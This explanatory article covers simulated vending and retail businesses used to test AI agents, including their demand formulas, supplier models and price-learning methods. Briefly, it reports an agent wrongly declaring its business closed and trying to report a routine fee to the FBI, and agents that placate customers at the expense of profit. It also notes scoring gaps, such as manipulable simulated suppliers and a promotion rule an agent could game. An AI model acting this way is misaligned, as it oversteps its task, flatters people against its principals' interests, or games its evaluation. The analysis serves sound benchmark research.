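# Simulated customers and suppliers in AI business-operation tests

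## What a simulated business contains

A simulated business is a computer program in which an AI agent runs a shop, a vending machine or an online store through weeks or months of simulated time. The agent is a language model that repeatedly reads the state of the business, uses a tool such as an email account, a price list or an order form, and reads the result. A program called the simulator generates the customers, suppliers, deliveries and costs, and advances the date. When the run ends, the testers calculate what the business is worth, which is usually the agent's score.

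Tests of this kind multiplied after February 2025, when Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents and also deploys real vending machines, published one about a single simulated machine. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) wanted to measure long-term coherence, meaning an agent's ability to carry on sensibly with one task over thousands of steps. They chose vending because each part of the job is easy on its own. The simulated economy was there mainly to keep the agent busy for a long time. Later teams have made the economy far more important, and some present their simulations as tests of commercial skill, but most keep the original's daily routine.

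### A day at the vending machine

The agent starts with $500 and nothing to sell. Its machine has four rows of three slots, half for small items and half for large ones, and costs $2 a day to operate. If the agent cannot pay that fee for ten days in a row, the run ends early.

Each morning the agent gets a message listing the previous day's sales and any new email. On the first day there is neither, so it uses Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for products that sell well in vending machines, and then for wholesalers near its address. Using any tool, including search, moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours.

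Next, the agent emails a few wholesalers to ask what they stock. It gets replies only from wholesalers that exist in the real world, and only after the next day begins. The simulator looks up the company through Perplexity and passes the findings to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which writes a reply in the wholesaler's name. To place an order, the agent must email the product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number for payment. The goods reach its storage a few days later, and it gets an email saying they have arrived.

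Products must be in the machine to sell, but the agent cannot move them there from storage itself. It gives written instructions to a sub-agent, a second AI agent whose tools simulate the physical work of filling the machine, setting prices, collecting cash and counting the remaining stock. When the agent is finished, it calls a tool that ends the day. Once a day, the simulator calculates how many units of each product customers bought, using a formula based on price, weekday, month, weather and the variety on offer. Sales cannot exceed the stock in the machine. The agent receives the results in a message the next morning, and the routine repeats for up to 2,000 messages per run.

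Small scheduling rules in the simulator can determine the outcome of a run. An order confirmation gives an expected delivery date, but the goods may arrive after the agent starts work that day. Several models assumed the goods were already there that morning, told the sub-agent to restock, got an error and concluded that something had gone badly wrong, when waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model with the best average result in the paper, declared the business closed in its shortest run and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

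### What the agent decides and what it faces

The agent decides which products to carry, whom to buy them from, how many to order, what to charge, when to restock and when to end the day. The simulator generates the agent's counterparties (the customers and suppliers it trades with) and determines how many people want a can of Red Bull at a given price and what a wholesaler will accept for a case. The agent never sees the numbers the simulator uses for demand or supply. It can influence demand only through its prices, selection and stock, and supply only through its emails and its choice of whom to send them to.

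The model has to infer the simulation's rules from what happens. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most profitable run, it ordered 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each and noted in the same email that it was selling six or seven a day, with peaks of eight to ten at weekends. Sales peaked at weekends because Backlund and Petersson's formula multiplies them by a factor for the day of the week. Claude had, in effect, inferred this rule from its sales figures. The one human who tried the task worked for five hours and did not notice the pattern.

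### Wholesale cost, margin and elasticity

The $1.95 in that order is the wholesale cost, the price the agent pays a supplier for one unit. Suppose the agent sells six cans a day at $3.00 each. The margin, which is the selling price minus the wholesale cost, is $1.05 a can, or 35 per cent of the price. The total margin is $6.30 a day before other costs, and the margin on two cans is enough to cover the daily fee.

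Whether a higher price would increase profit depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in units sold for a one per cent change in price. With an elasticity of −2, raising the price by 10 per cent to $3.30 cuts sales by 20 per cent, to an average of 4.8 cans a day. The margin is now $1.35 a can, so the daily profit is $6.48, slightly more than before. With an elasticity of −3, the same price rise cuts sales to 4.2 cans a day and reduces the daily profit to $5.67.

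Now let the agent find a supplier who charges $1.50. The elasticity in this table is −2 throughout:

| Wholesale cost | Daily profit at $3.00 (6 cans) | Daily profit at $3.30 (4.8 cans) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.95 | $6.30 | $6.48 |
| $1.50 | $9.00 | $8.64 |

At a selling price of $3.00, switching to the cheaper supplier raises profit by 43 per cent, while choosing between the two selling prices changes profit by only 3 or 4 per cent. The better selling price also depends on the supplier. The agent should charge $3.30 when it buys at $1.95, and $3.00 when it buys at $1.50. So an agent cannot set prices well without knowing what its goods cost, and it loses part of the gain from a cheaper supplier if it doesn't adjust its selling price.

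A bad enough price does more damage than this example suggests. In Backlund and Petersson's results, GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, charged too little. It sold 473 units on average, compared with the human's 344, but finished with $582, compared with the human's $844.

The invented margin is close to what designers of these simulations consider normal. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of twenty vending machines that share a warehouse, assumes margins of 30 to 40 per cent on drinks and 50 to 60 per cent on snacks. Its elasticities range from 2.4 to 3.5 in size, depending on a machine's location, such as a factory or an office.

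### The main environments

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025, keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but extends the run to a year, with 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after a deal, and even trusted ones can go out of business. Deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, describes it as a test of reliability over long periods, which was also the aim of the first version.

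Most of the teams that followed in 2026 changed how the counterparties work. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) object that suppliers played by a language model answer differently from run to run and that an agent can manipulate them. In their simulation, the agent runs up to four online stores. Fixed program rules decide every price and concession, and a language model only puts the decisions into words. The products and suppliers come from the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall.

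Other tests leave out conversation with suppliers and concentrate on realistic trade. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates demand for 96 supermarket products from the sales records of Dominick's, a grocery chain, and offers five suppliers for each product. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 98,843 products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. Its agent holds no stock. Each customer order triggers a purchase from the supplier at that day's price, and the program simulates supplier behaviour only by changing prices, withdrawing products or delaying shipments. AutoVend has the simplest supply side, with fixed costs and delivery in three days.

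Some of the newer environments include rival sellers. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a cross-border wholesale shop, and buyers choose between it and competitors that change their own prices, stock and advertising. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a fictional clothing store with 40 program-run vendors and scripted rivals that take customers if the agent sets prices carelessly.

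The most recent tests also vary who does the work and what can go wrong. *KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) simulates an Indian neighbourhood shop in which four copies of one model serve as manager, cashier, helper and bookkeeper. Customers and suppliers write in English, Hindi or a mixture of the two. *AhaBench* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience, includes a 365-day vending business with refunds, phishing emails, machine faults and late deliveries.

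| Environment | Date | Business | Customers | Suppliers | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Feb 2025 | One vending machine | Formula with numbers from GPT-4o | Language model | Products and suppliers, not demand |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Nov 2025 | One vending machine | Formula, plus refund demands | Language model, sometimes dishonest | Products and suppliers, not demand |
| RetailBench | Mar 2026 | Supermarket | Formula | Program | Grocery sales records |
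| MerchantBench | Jul 2026 | Online shop without stock | Formula | Program events | Products and demand histories |
| E-Commerce Bench | Aug 2026 | Up to four online stores | Formula | Program rules, worded by a language model | Platform products and suppliers |
| Business Arena | Aug 2026 | Cross-border wholesale shop | Simulated buyers who compare sellers | Simulated, with offers from real listings | Alibaba.com listings, tariffs, demand cycles |
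| StoreBench | Oct 2026 | Online clothing store | Formula | Program | None |
| AutoVend | Oct 2026 | Twenty vending machines | Formula | Fixed costs, no bargaining | Sales records from 99 machines |
| KiranaBench | Oct 2026 | Indian general store | Formula, plus counter customers worded by a language model | Program rules, worded by a language model | National consumption survey |

The last column needs some care. Fan and colleagues point out that the products and suppliers in both versions of Vending-Bench have real names, but a language model made up the prices, demand and elasticities. AutoVend uses records of 220,128 units sold, but only for the volume and mix of sales. Its designers chose the margins and elasticities, which determine the most profitable price.

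The environments also differ in how they limit what the agent can do in a day. In E-Commerce Bench, a working day has 600 minutes, and a message to suppliers takes 30 of them whether it goes to one supplier or ten. StoreBench divides the day into windows, each with a fixed number of operations, and reading a report uses one operation, just as shipping an order does. AutoVend charges 35 yuan for each visit to a machine but nothing for thinking.

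### Where the money comes from

The original Vending-Bench scores the agent on the total of its cash, the cash still in the machine and the unsold stock at its wholesale cost. Ordering 60 cans for $117 therefore doesn't change the score, because $117 in cash becomes $117 in stock. The score rises when a customer pays more for a can than the can cost, and falls with each daily fee. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", so cans left over on the last day count for nothing. Business Arena and StoreBench credit leftover stock at a reduced salvage value. Unlike the other tests, StoreBench doesn't score by money alone. Growth in the store's assets makes up 70 per cent of its score, and the rest rewards prompt shipping, proper handling of returns and regular attendance.

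Apart from the starting cash, all the money in a Vending-Bench score comes from simulated customers, and the largest deductions are usually payments to simulated suppliers. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Andon Labs leaderboard with an average balance of $15,515 after a year. It started with $500 and owed about $730 in daily fees over the year, so its customers must have paid it at least $15,700 more than it paid its suppliers.

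The final balance depends on the agent's decisions and on numbers that a person or a model put into the simulator. The most important of these is base sales, the number of units a product sells on an ordinary day at its normal price. If the base sales of every product were doubled, an agent that keeps its machine full would earn roughly twice as much with the same quality of judgment. The supply side has a similar weakness if Fan and colleagues are right that suppliers played by language models can be talked into absurd prices. A discount won that way adds as much to the final balance as one won by comparing wholesalers.

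## How a formula turns a price into sales

Most simulated businesses use a formula to calculate what customers buy, once a day or, in some environments, once an hour. Most of these formulas start from a product's base sales and its reference price, the price at which it achieves those sales. They differ in how sales change when the agent charges a different price, and that determines which price earns the most, how much a discount is worth and whether one product takes customers from another. Elasticities appear below without their minus sign.

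### Vending-Bench's five steps

In Backlund and Petersson's demand model, GPT-4o makes up an elasticity, a reference price and base sales for each product, and the simulator stores them. The simulator then takes the percentage difference between the agent's price and the reference price, applies the elasticity to it, and multiplies base sales by the result. Further multipliers adjust for the weekday, the month and the weather, so a sunny weekend in June brings more sales than a rainy Monday in February. A variety multiplier rewards a good choice of products and penalises too many, cutting sales by up to half. Finally, the simulator adds random noise, rounds to a whole number and keeps the result between zero and the stock in the machine.

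The formula multiplies sales by calendar and weather factors, so a busy day raises sales by the same proportion at every price. The most profitable price is therefore the same on the sunny June weekend and the wet February Monday, as long as the machine doesn't sell out. An agent that notices the weekend peak should bring more stock but raise the price only if stock is short.

Backlund and Petersson print no equation for the price step. The simplest reading of their description is a straight line:

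> sales = base sales × (1 − elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price)

The last of the five steps fits this reading, because a straight line gives negative sales at high prices and the simulator would need a floor at zero. The random noise could also make a floor necessary.

Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2.00, an elasticity of 1.5, base sales of 6 cans a day and a wholesale cost of $0.80 a can, and that the other multipliers are all 1. Each 10-cent increase in price is 5 per cent of the reference price, so it cuts daily sales by 7.5 per cent of 6 cans, or 0.45 of a can. The last column shows the profit if the agent finds a supplier that charges half as much.

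| Price | Cans sold per day | Daily profit at $0.80 cost | Daily profit at $0.40 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 8.25 | $5.78 | $9.08 |
| $1.87 | 6.6 | $7.04 | $9.68 |
| $2.00 | 6.0 | $7.20 | $9.60 |
| $2.07 | 5.7 | $7.22 | $9.50 |
| $2.50 | 3.75 | $6.38 | $7.88 |
| $3.00 | 1.5 | $3.30 | $3.90 |

The best price is about $2.07, which earns two cents a day more than the reference price. Halving the wholesale cost raises the best profit to about $9.68 a day, and an agent that left the price at $2.00 would still earn $9.60. As with the Red Bull cans earlier, the cheaper supplier matters far more than fine-tuning the price, adding about $2.40 a day rather than a few cents.

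Small pricing errors matter so little because the profit curve is flat near its top. With these numbers, a price that is $d away from the best one loses 4.5 × d² dollars a day. An error of 10 cents costs less than 5 cents a day, while an error of a dollar costs $4.50, which is most of the profit. The best price is halfway between the wholesale cost and the price at which sales reach zero, which is $3.33 here.

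The result depends on GPT-4o having chosen a reference price close to the most profitable one. If the elasticity were 3, the most profitable price would fall to $1.73 and earn $7.84, 9 per cent more than the reference price earns. That increase is still smaller than the gain from the cheaper supplier.

### When the elasticity stays constant

On a straight line, the elasticity changes with the price. The drink above has an elasticity of 1.5 at $2.00, but by $3.00 it has risen to 9, because the same loss of 0.45 of a can is now a large share of a small number. Many demand models instead keep the elasticity the same at every price:

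> sales = base sales × (price ÷ reference price)^(−elasticity)

Schaller and Boyd (2026), in *Estimating Price Elasticity Matrices*, use this form for shops with many products. Under this form, the most profitable price is the wholesale cost times e/(e − 1), where e is the elasticity. When e is 1.5, the multiple is 3, so the agent should charge $2.40 for the drink that costs $0.80, and it earns $7.30 a day. If the cost halves, the best price also halves to $1.20, and the agent sells almost 13 cans a day and earns $10.33.

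The two formulas give the same sales at $2.00, but their best prices respond differently to a change in cost. When the cost drops by 40 cents, the best price falls by 20 cents with the straight line and by $1.20 with the constant-elasticity curve. An agent that applied the textbook multiple in the straight-line market would charge $2.40, sell 4.2 cans and earn $6.72, about 7 per cent less than it could.

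The multiple also breaks down when the elasticity is 1 or less. Raising the price then never lowers revenue and keeps reducing the cost of stock, so no finite price is best. *EcoGym* (2026), a set of simulated economies for testing AI agents, gives guideline elasticities of exactly 1 for necessities such as rice and milk, 2 for fruit and drinks, and 3 for sweets and alcohol. These figures apply to whole groups of products. A separate parameter makes products within a group compete, so a shop that raised the price of one kind of rice would still lose sales of it to the others. But if the group elasticity is constant, raising the prices of all necessities together would bring in the same revenue from fewer goods. The guidelines also set each reference price equal to the wholesale price, so base sales are what the shop would sell if it sold at cost.

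### E-Commerce Bench's chain of factors

Fan and colleagues publish their whole equation. Expected demand for a product is its base sales multiplied by six factors: the response to price, the weekend, any promotion the store has joined, the month, current events and the store's reputation. Weekends multiply demand by 1.3. A July heatwave triples demand in appliance stores and multiplies it by 0.3 in sports stores. Base sales come from the middle of the category's monthly sales range on the platform, divided by 30 and then by 10 to represent one store's share. Another number depends on the type of store and ranges from 0.2 for shoes and bags to 9 for food.

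The price response has one of four shapes, depending on the product's category. The table compares them using a strength of 3 for the linear and exponential shapes, 2 for constant elasticity and 4 for the quadratic, all within the ranges that Fan and colleagues give. Each entry is a multiplier on base sales.

| Shape | Categories | Half the reference price | 20% below | At reference | 20% above | 50% above |
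|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Exponential | 16 | 4.48 | 1.82 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Constant elasticity | 17 | 4.00 | 1.56 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Quadratic | 16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 | 0 |

With an exponential demand formula, each extra yuan on the price cuts demand by the same percentage. The most profitable price is the wholesale cost plus a fixed sum, so when a supplier charges one yuan less per unit, the agent should also charge one yuan less.

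The quadratic shape is the odd one because it gives the same sales for a price below the reference as for a price the same distance above it, so a discount reduces sales. In this example, nobody buys at half price. It's hard to see why discounts would reduce sales for every product in 16 of the 60 categories, although people sometimes distrust goods that look too cheap.

The curve is level at the reference price, so a small increase from there reduces sales very little. The best price is therefore above the reference for any product whose wholesale cost is below it. If the wholesale cost is half the reference price and the strength is 4, the best price is about 17 per cent above the reference, and charging it raises the day's gross profit by almost a fifth. A discount also lowers sales, so an agent that tried one could reasonably but wrongly conclude that something else had caused the fall.

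In E-Commerce Bench, high prices also lead buyers to return more products. A price 30 per cent above the reference price raises the return rate by half. Even so, Fan and colleagues conclude that the price paid to the supplier affects profit per unit more than any choice of selling price. In their two worked examples, a fashion item and a snack, buying at the supplier's lowest acceptable price instead of its opening quote multiplies unit profit by 2.4 and 2.8 respectively. This is consistent with the drink example, although the two simulators use different demand equations.

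### A promotion day

When a store joins a promotion, demand rises with the discount, up to 30 per cent off, and customers also become more sensitive to price. In the year's largest sale, a 30 per cent discount multiplies demand by 3.5 and doubles the strength of the price response. If the products in the table start at their reference prices, these two effects together multiply demand by 9.8 for the linear product, 14.6 for the constant-elasticity product and 21 for the exponential product.

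For the quadratic product, a 30 per cent discount during the biggest sale of the year multiplies sales by 0.98, so the agent would give up 30 per cent of its price and sell slightly less than on an ordinary day. A 10 per cent discount would raise sales by about 69 per cent. The printed equation also measures the discount from the agent's own posted price. Unless some other rule forbids it, a store could raise its price by 43 per cent, take 30 per cent off, and get the full promotion bonus while customers pay the reference price.

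Multipliers of 10 or 20 would produce unrealistically high sales on their own, so the simulator applies two capacity terms, one for the category and one for the store. Each has the form K/(K + D), where K is the capacity and D is the demand that has built up. The term is close to 1 when D is small, so it changes little, but as D grows large, total sales level off just below K. Fan and colleagues give the example of one accessory on a promotion Saturday. The six factors raised its expected sales to 128.2 units, the category term divided that by 7.5 to leave about 17, and the store term removed roughly half of those. The store sold 9.

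Dividing by 7.5 means that combined demand in the category was 6.5 times the category's capacity. If the agent had doubled that demand with still deeper discounts, total sales in the category would have risen by only 7 per cent before the store term, and by less after it. On such a day, the agent could charge more and lose almost no sales, while extra sales would recover almost none of the money it gave up in a discount. The agent can't see either capacity, only that its discounts sold nine units when it should have sold far more.

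Finally, the simulator rounds expected sales to a whole number. If expected sales are 9.4 units, it sells 10 with a probability of 40 per cent and 9 otherwise, so slow-selling products keep the correct average over time. The random draw depends on the product and the date, so runs with the same actions produce the same sales.

### AutoVend: customers who can buy nothing

The formulas so far work out demand for each product and then adjust it. AutoVend, Shi and colleagues' simulation of twenty vending machines, instead models the customer's choice among the products on a machine. Each product has a score called its attraction, which starts from the product's popularity and falls as its price rises, with a constant elasticity between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the location. Attraction also depends on stock. If the machine is half full, every product's attraction falls to about 71 per cent of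 its normal value. A product with only two units on display gets two-fifths of its normal attraction, because the formula counts five units as a full display.

Buying nothing also has a weight, U. If W is the sum of all the products' attractions, the expected number of purchases is U × W ÷ (U + W), which cannot exceed U however attractive the machine becomes. The capacity terms in E-Commerce Bench follow a curve of the same shape. Each purchase then goes to a product in proportion to its attraction. Weather and holidays change the attractions. A random factor raises or lowers the whole day's purchases and partly carries over to the next day, so good days tend to come in runs.

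Suppose a machine offers cola, water and crisps with attractions of 30, 20 and 10, and U is 30. The machine sells 20 items a day, 10 of them cola. The price of cola then rises by 10 per cent, with an elasticity of 2.4.

| | Before | Cola 10% dearer | Everything 10% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cola | 10.0 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Water | 6.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Crisps | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Total | 20.0 | 19.3 | 18.4 |

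When only cola's price rises, cola sales fall by about 15 per cent, but the machine's total sales fall by less than 4 per cent, because half of the customers who give up cola buy water or crisps instead. Raising all three prices reduces total sales by 8 per cent. An agent that judged each price by that product's own sales would set its prices too low, because it would count customers who switched to another product as lost.

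The effect is much stronger with AutoVend's real parameters. To set the scale of demand, Shi and colleagues use a reference shelf that fills each machine with its most attractive products, five units of each. That shelf is so attractive compared with buying nothing that purchases are almost at their maximum. By their equations, doubling every price on it would cut expected purchases by only about 11 per cent where the elasticity is 2.4, and by about 23 per cent where it is 3.5. Doubling the price of a single product would cut that product's sales by roughly 80 to 90 per cent.

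AutoVend lets an agent charge at most twice the suggested price. On a well-stocked machine, the equations favour charging that maximum for every product, although elasticities of 2.4 to 3.5 seem to be a reason for caution. The instructions tell the agent that a fuller machine sells faster and that a price change can help at one site and hurt at another. They don't indicate that changing all the prices together has a different effect from changing one.

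### RetailBench: choosing within a category

RetailBench also uses a choice model, but its supermarket customers choose separately in each product category. The simulator first calculates each product's attraction, which falls exponentially with its price in dollars. The strength of this effect varies through the year, so the price of soup can matter more to shoppers in one season than in another. The simulator then combines the attractions of all the soups on the shelf into one number, G. Each of the day's shoppers buys a soup with probability G/(1 + G), and the buyers divide among the soups according to their attractions.

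AutoVend and RetailBench differ in which products compete. In AutoVend, a price cut on cola takes the same percentage of sales from crisps as from another cola. In RetailBench, it takes sales from other soft drinks but doesn't affect toothpaste. The shelf holds only 40 of the store's 96 products, and the rest don't sell even if they are in the stockroom. If an agent puts six similar drinks on the shelf, they compete for the same shoppers, while a category with no products on the shelf earns nothing.

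RetailBench also limits the advantage of cheap suppliers. About one sale in twenty produces a customer review, with a rating that depends on the quality of the supplier's goods. Recent ratings raise or lower the product's attraction, so a cheaper supplier increases the margin at once but may reduce sales some weeks later. The Vending-Bench formula cannot represent this tradeoff.

### Very expensive goods

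A real vending machine sells few $200 gadgets, but most of these formulas compare a price only with the product's own reference price. Backlund and Petersson's description of Vending-Bench includes nothing that lowers an item's sales because it is expensive, so a $200 gadget at its reference price gets its full base sales, just as a $2 drink does. The result depends on the base sales, which GPT-4o generates. If GPT-4o set them at one gadget every two days, and the agent could buy gadgets for $150, the gadget would earn an average of $25 a day, more than three times the profit on the drink. Rounding might prevent this, because half a unit a day could round down to zero unless the noise pushed it up.

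E-Commerce Bench's published equation has a similar gap. It gives every product in a category the same base sales, whatever its reference price. Pet supplies are one category, with reference prices from ¥8 to ¥150. A ¥150 pet product therefore sells as many units at its reference price as an ¥8 one does at its own, and its margin per unit is almost twenty times as large if cost is the same share of price for both. The more expensive product ties up more cash, but otherwise an agent should nearly always prefer it.

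AutoVend mostly avoids the problem. Its agent can choose only from a list of products that real machines have sold, and each product's popularity comes from its sales record. An expensive item that rarely sold therefore has a low attraction from the start.

A price formula can miss the gains a real shop makes by changing its products, because the agent in these simulations can only choose products as they are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports on a real shop that the AI company Anthropic runs with its own agents and Andon Labs. The shop first lost money on tungsten cubes, small blocks of very heavy metal, but the cubes became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser engraving machine to customise them.

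### What the customers don't do

A formula that treats each product separately leaves out substitution. Schaller and Boyd represent substitution with a table of elasticities that has a row and a column for every product. The diagonal gives the effect of each product's price on its own sales, and the other entries give its effect on the sales of other products. A shop with 96 products needs 9,216 numbers, far too many to estimate from ordinary sales records, so Schaller and Boyd propose a simpler structure for the table. Apart from the variety multiplier, Vending-Bench's description covers only the effect of a product's price on its own sales. Shi and colleagues' order formula for MerchantBench, the online shop that holds no stock, also leaves out other products' prices. It multiplies a product's recorded daily demand by a constant-elasticity price term, the store's rating and the listing's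 exposure.

Customers also have little memory. Vending-Bench's five steps contain nothing about how yesterday's customers fared, although Andon Labs added refund demands in the second version. Where later simulators do include memory, it usually belongs to the store as a whole:

- In E-Commerce Bench, a new store gets about 35 per cent of full demand. If it has no returns or cancellations, this rises to 65 per cent once it has shipped 500 units. Low prices at the start can therefore pay off later.
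- In MerchantBench, the store's star rating multiplies demand by anything from 0.10 to 1.20. Stores start at 4.0 stars, and falling below 3.8 costs them a fifth of their sales.
- In *CoffeeBench* (2026), where AI agents run competing firms in a simulated coffee trade, a shop that always has an item in stock gradually wins regular customers for it. When it runs out, its customers go to the rival shop.

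In the published equations for E-Commerce Bench, AutoVend, RetailBench and MerchantBench, customers don't remember past prices. Those who paid double yesterday are no less willing to buy today, and customers don't stock up during a sale and then stay away the following week. An agent can therefore try a very high price for one day, lose some of that day's sales and return to the old price with almost no lasting damage.

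StoreBench is harder to judge because Raghuvanshi and colleagues list its demand factors without printing the formula. The factors include popularity, elasticity, season, the quality of the product description and how attractive the listing is, but not a customer's past experience. In some scenarios, rival stores take a larger share of customers when the agent's listings are less attractive than theirs. High prices can therefore lose customers to rivals, an effect the other single-store formulas lack.

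Of the six environments discussed here, only EcoGym and CoffeeBench include haggling. In the other four, customers pay the posted price or buy nothing, and the agent can't offer private discounts. Haggling and private discounts matter a lot on real machines. Andon Labs reports in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents regularly put pleasing customers above making a profit, and that none had earned a meaningful profit despite frequent help from staff. In one case, an agent sold credits at its happy-hour price, which the company describes as effectively a loan on terrible terms.

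## Learning unknown demand by trying prices

Because the numbers in these formulas are hidden, the agent can learn how well a product sells at a new price only by charging that price for a while. If the price is bad, the agent loses profit for as long as the trial lasts. The results may also be hard to interpret, because sales vary by chance, seasons and promotions change demand at the same time, and when a product sells out, the agent can't tell how many more customers wanted it.

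### How long a price test takes

Suppose a product sells an average of six units a day at one price and five at a higher price, and that daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for purchases that arrive independently. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so after n days at each price the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √((6 + 5)/n). The true difference is one unit, which equals two standard errors when n is 44. The agent therefore needs 88 days, almost a quarter of a simulated year, to test one price change on one product. Even then, the measured difference will be smaller than the true one, and so less than two standard errors, about half the time.

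AutoVend's sales are noisier than this because a random factor makes a whole machine busy or quiet for the day. With the variance that Shi and colleagues estimated from real machines, the same test takes about 133 days at each price, but the whole run lasts only 180 days. The agent can shorten the test by using several similar machines at once, or by looking at the product's share of its machine's sales, since the random factor raises or lowers sales of all the machine's products together.

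Finding out which of two prices earns more is much harder. The drink with a wholesale cost of $0.80 and straight-line demand sells six cans a day at $2.00 and five at $2.22, and the daily profits differ by 9 cents. An agent would have to try each price for about 26 years before that difference reached two standard errors. It does far better if it assumes a shape for the demand curve, fits the curve to sales at a few prices and uses it to calculate the best price.

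The test prices should usually be far apart. To detect the slope of the drink's demand curve, the agent needs about 56 days at each of two prices set 10 cents above and below the best one, but only a little over two days at each if they are set 50 cents above and below. The wider test loses 25 times as much profit per day but takes a twenty-fifth of the time, so either test costs about $5. The wider test also leaves more of the run to use the result. However, if the real demand curve bends, a straight line through two distant prices can give the wrong slope near the best price.

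### Seasons, promotions and empty shelves

Chance matters much less in E-Commerce Bench, where sales have no random variation apart from rounding. Even so, Fan and colleagues expect elasticity to stay hidden all year, because sales are also multiplied by four other factors that the agent can't see. For example, if a product has a constant elasticity of 2, raising its price by 10 per cent cuts sales by 17 per cent. But if the agent raises the price on a Saturday, when the weekend multiplies sales by 1.3, it sees sales rise by 7 per cent.

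A careful agent could avoid most of this confusion. If it changes a price between a Tuesday and a Wednesday in a week with no promotion or special event, the base sales, month and weekday factors are the same on both days, and the store's reputation hardly changes. Dividing one day's sales by the other's cancels these factors and leaves the response to price, weakened by the two capacity terms. A two-day test could therefore reveal a good deal about a product that sells enough units that rounding doesn't matter.

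Stockouts cause a different kind of error. When a product sells out, the agent sees censored demand, meaning that sales give only a lower limit on what customers wanted. Suppose demand averages six units a day at one price and five at another, as before, but the shelf holds only five units each morning. Average sales are then about 4.5 and 4.1, so a one-unit difference in demand shows up as only about a third of a unit in sales, and customers seem much less sensitive to price than they are. An agent that raised its price on this evidence might do well while stock was short, but it would overcharge once there was enough stock.

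Leaving out the days when the product sold out makes the estimate worse, because those are mostly days of high demand. Without them, the two averages fall to 3.2 and 3.0. In AutoVend, the agent never learns how many customers found the shelf empty, so the only reliable remedy is to keep enough stock during the test.

### How pricing algorithms experiment

Economists and computer scientists have studied for decades how a seller can learn demand by trying prices. They measure a pricing method by its regret, the profit lost compared with always charging the best price. They often treat pricing as a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rothschild described pricing this way in 1974.

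IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits Robert Kleinberg and Thomson Leighton with founding the study of learning from posted prices. In their 2003 paper, a seller with unlimited stock meets T customers one after another. Each customer has a private maximum price, and the seller learns only whether they buy. When these maximum prices all come from one fixed distribution, regret grows at least as fast as √T, whatever method the seller uses. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) explains that Kleinberg and Leighton also gave a method whose regret grows only slightly faster, like √(T log T), under some assumptions about the demand curve.

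The survey puts this loss at roughly 100 customers' revenue for a seller who serves 10,000, or 1 per cent. By the same rule of thumb, a seller with 100 customers loses 10 per cent, so learning takes a larger share of revenue in a short run. If customers' limits can change in the worst possible way instead of following a fixed distribution, regret grows like T^(2/3), or about 460 customers' revenue for 10,000 customers.

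The square root has a fairly simple explanation when the seller knows the shape of the demand curve. Suppose the seller experiments for the first n of T periods, where n is much smaller than T, and then charges the price it calculates to be best. The loss from experimenting is proportional to n. The error in the calculated price shrinks like 1/√n. Because the profit curve is flat at the top, the loss in each later period is proportional to the square of that error, so it shrinks like 1/n. In suitable units, the total loss is n + T/n, which is smallest when n equals √T.

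This method is called explore-then-commit. Besbes and Zeevi (2008), in *Dynamic Pricing Without Knowing the Demand Function*, study such methods for a seller with limited stock and a fixed selling season. They measure regret as the percentage of revenue lost compared with a seller who knows the demand curve, and find that it shrinks towards zero as stock and demand grow together. One of their methods assumes a shape for the curve, and another assumes almost nothing about it. The first learns faster if the assumed shape is right but can settle on a poor price if it is wrong. *Localized exploration in contextual dynamic pricing achieves dimension-free regret* (2024) adds a middle stage, in which the seller makes small price changes, which lose little revenue, around its first estimate before committing.

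Other algorithms never stop experimenting completely. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm calculates an average profit for each price and adds a margin for uncertainty, which is large when it has tried the price only a few times. It charges the price with the highest total. Say it has sold the drink at $2.00 for 40 days, with an average profit of $7.20, and at $2.50 for four days, with an average of $6.38. With a margin of two standard errors, the totals are $8.13 and $9.67, so it tries $2.50 again. If the averages hold, it returns to $2.00 once it has spent a total of about 15 days at $2.50.

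Thompson sampling chooses prices partly at random. It keeps a probability distribution for the profit at each price, draws one value from each distribution and charges the price with the highest draw. A price with a 10 per cent chance of being the best is therefore charged in about 10 per cent of trials. With a fixed list of prices and unchanging demand, the regret of both methods grows roughly like √T, but they learn about each price separately and may need many sales. Chhabra and Das found in *Learning the Demand Curve in Posted-Price Digital Goods Auctions* that upper-confidence-bound algorithms can be slow to settle despite their good guarantees.

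Stockouts slow learning further, because the results of a trial depend on both the price and the stock. The simple baseline in *Optimal Nonparametric Dynamic Pricing with Censored Demand and Adversarial Inventory* (2026) keeps a separate estimate for each combination of price and stock, and its regret grows like T^(3/4). The paper's better algorithm estimates the chance that demand reaches one unit, two units, three units and so on, so a day that starts with five units in stock also helps to estimate demand on a day that starts with three. This reduces the growth of regret to T^(2/3).

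### When a seller stops learning too soon

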